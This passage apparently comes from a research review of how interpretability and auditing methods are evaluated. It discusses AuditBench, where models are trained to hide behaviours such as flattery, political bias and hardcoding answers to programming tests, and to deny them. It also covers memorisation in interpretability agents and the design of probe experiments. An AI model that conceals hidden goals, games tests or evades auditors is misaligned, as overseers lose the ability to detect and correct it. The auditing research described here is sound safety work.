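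Mueller and colleagues tested methods on the same tasks in different models, so their results can show whether a method's success carries over. One task is to complete sentences like "Ann and Tom went home, and Tom gave the book to". Patching each connection separately had an error of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where choosing connections at random gave 0.72. Tests on GPT-2 alone would have made the method look nearly perfect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because it took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples.

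The grid has gaps because GPT-2 Small can't do most of the tasks. In the track on concepts, the benchmark also discards every example that the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether a method explains a model's errors, which auditors often need to know. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large gains on this track from non-linear methods, but it uses the same benchmark and has the same limits.

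Mueller and colleagues cite SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, as comparing methods within only one class, SAEs. A high rank on it doesn't establish that an SAE beats a simple probe.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instead vary how a model acquired the behaviour an auditor should find. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder training used transcripts with the confessions edited out, and the harsher training also penalised the original confessions. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using one tool at a time,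 then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding tools that read or change activations had these average effects:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Harsher training |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations | less than 1 point of change | 3.8 points worse |

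A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made these tools look useful in general. But the milder training may not be the whole explanation, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had the milder training. Their example of a successful SAE, which raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, comes from one of those 12 models.

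A low score can also result from how the investigator uses a tool. For a model that secretly hardcodes answers to programming tests, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the investigator never called it. A stronger investigator might reverse some of the rankings, so the scores measure each tool and the investigator together. The main results also all use the same base model, and every target is a single model in conversation. Aghzal and colleagues know of no interpretability benchmark for agents. They argue that one would have to specify an environment and a distribution of runs, and record what actually triggered each failure.

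### Tests that a model can pass from memory

Researchers increasingly use language models to do interpretability research, and often test these models on whether they can reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such a system on Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The system received the components of a known circuit, ran its own experiments and described what each component does. A second model, GPT-5, compared these descriptions with those in six published analyses, and the system seemed competitive with human experts.

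Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to describe, without running any experiments, the circuit that completes sentences like the example about Ann and Tom. Claude listed the attention heads and their functions. There were signs that the judge, GPT-5, had memorized the circuit too. For another circuit, Claude's guess at the algorithm was close to the published one. None of this was obvious from the system's normal output, which rarely used the original paper's terms and contained mistakes.

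To find out how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues manipulated the evidence. They replaced each experimental result with

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

A system that worked only from memory would do equally well at any noise level α. The tested system's accuracy barely changed at lower noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it did use the experiments. At lower noise, it may have relied on memory or recovered the real pattern despite the noise. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on that circuit fell at much lower noise, memory probably contributed to the original score.

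The published answers may also be wrong. One analysis describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 samples of ordinary text that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system whose answer differs from the published one might therefore be right. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two heads and check how much the model's predictions change, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. Groupings that did well on this measure tended to match the experts' groupings on four of five circuits, but on the fifth the two were almost unrelated.

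### Which comparisons to run first

Testing every combination would take a lot of computation. Two settings, three models, three tasks and five wordings of the instruction make 90 combinations, which at 600 positives each would require 54,000 episodes, not counting negatives. A smaller study is manageable, at least with small open models. Mohsin and Rahman's entire project took about 606 GPU-hours on two ordinary graphics cards, or roughly 13 days if both ran constantly.

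Researchers should start with the tests that need no new episodes. They can train a metadata classifier on existing episodes, and rescore those episodes with the instruction or a placebo passage deleted. Next, they can collect about 300 honest episodes from the target setting, which would be enough to detect a large change in the false-alarm rate.

After that, testing the probe on a few dozen agents that receive the instruction and refuse it may settle the main question. If the probe flags 85% of 30 refusers, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 60%, so the probe can't distinguish refusing from obeying in that setting. The full comparison of drops, which needs hundreds of positives, is worth running only if these tests don't settle the question or if someone needs to know whether the failure is equally severe in both settings.

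To extend the result, researchers can start from one base combination and change the model, the task and the wording separately. But these changes can interact. In AuditBench, the activation tools became about 7 points less helpful after a switch from documents to conversations, and about 10 points less helpful after a switch to the harsher training. If these effects added up, the tools should have lowered the success rate by about 10 points when both changed, but they lowered it by only 3.8. Testing one extra combination that changes everything at once can reveal such an interaction. With four factors, this plan requires six combinations instead of 90, and researchers can add more if the extra one doesn't match the sum of the separate effects.
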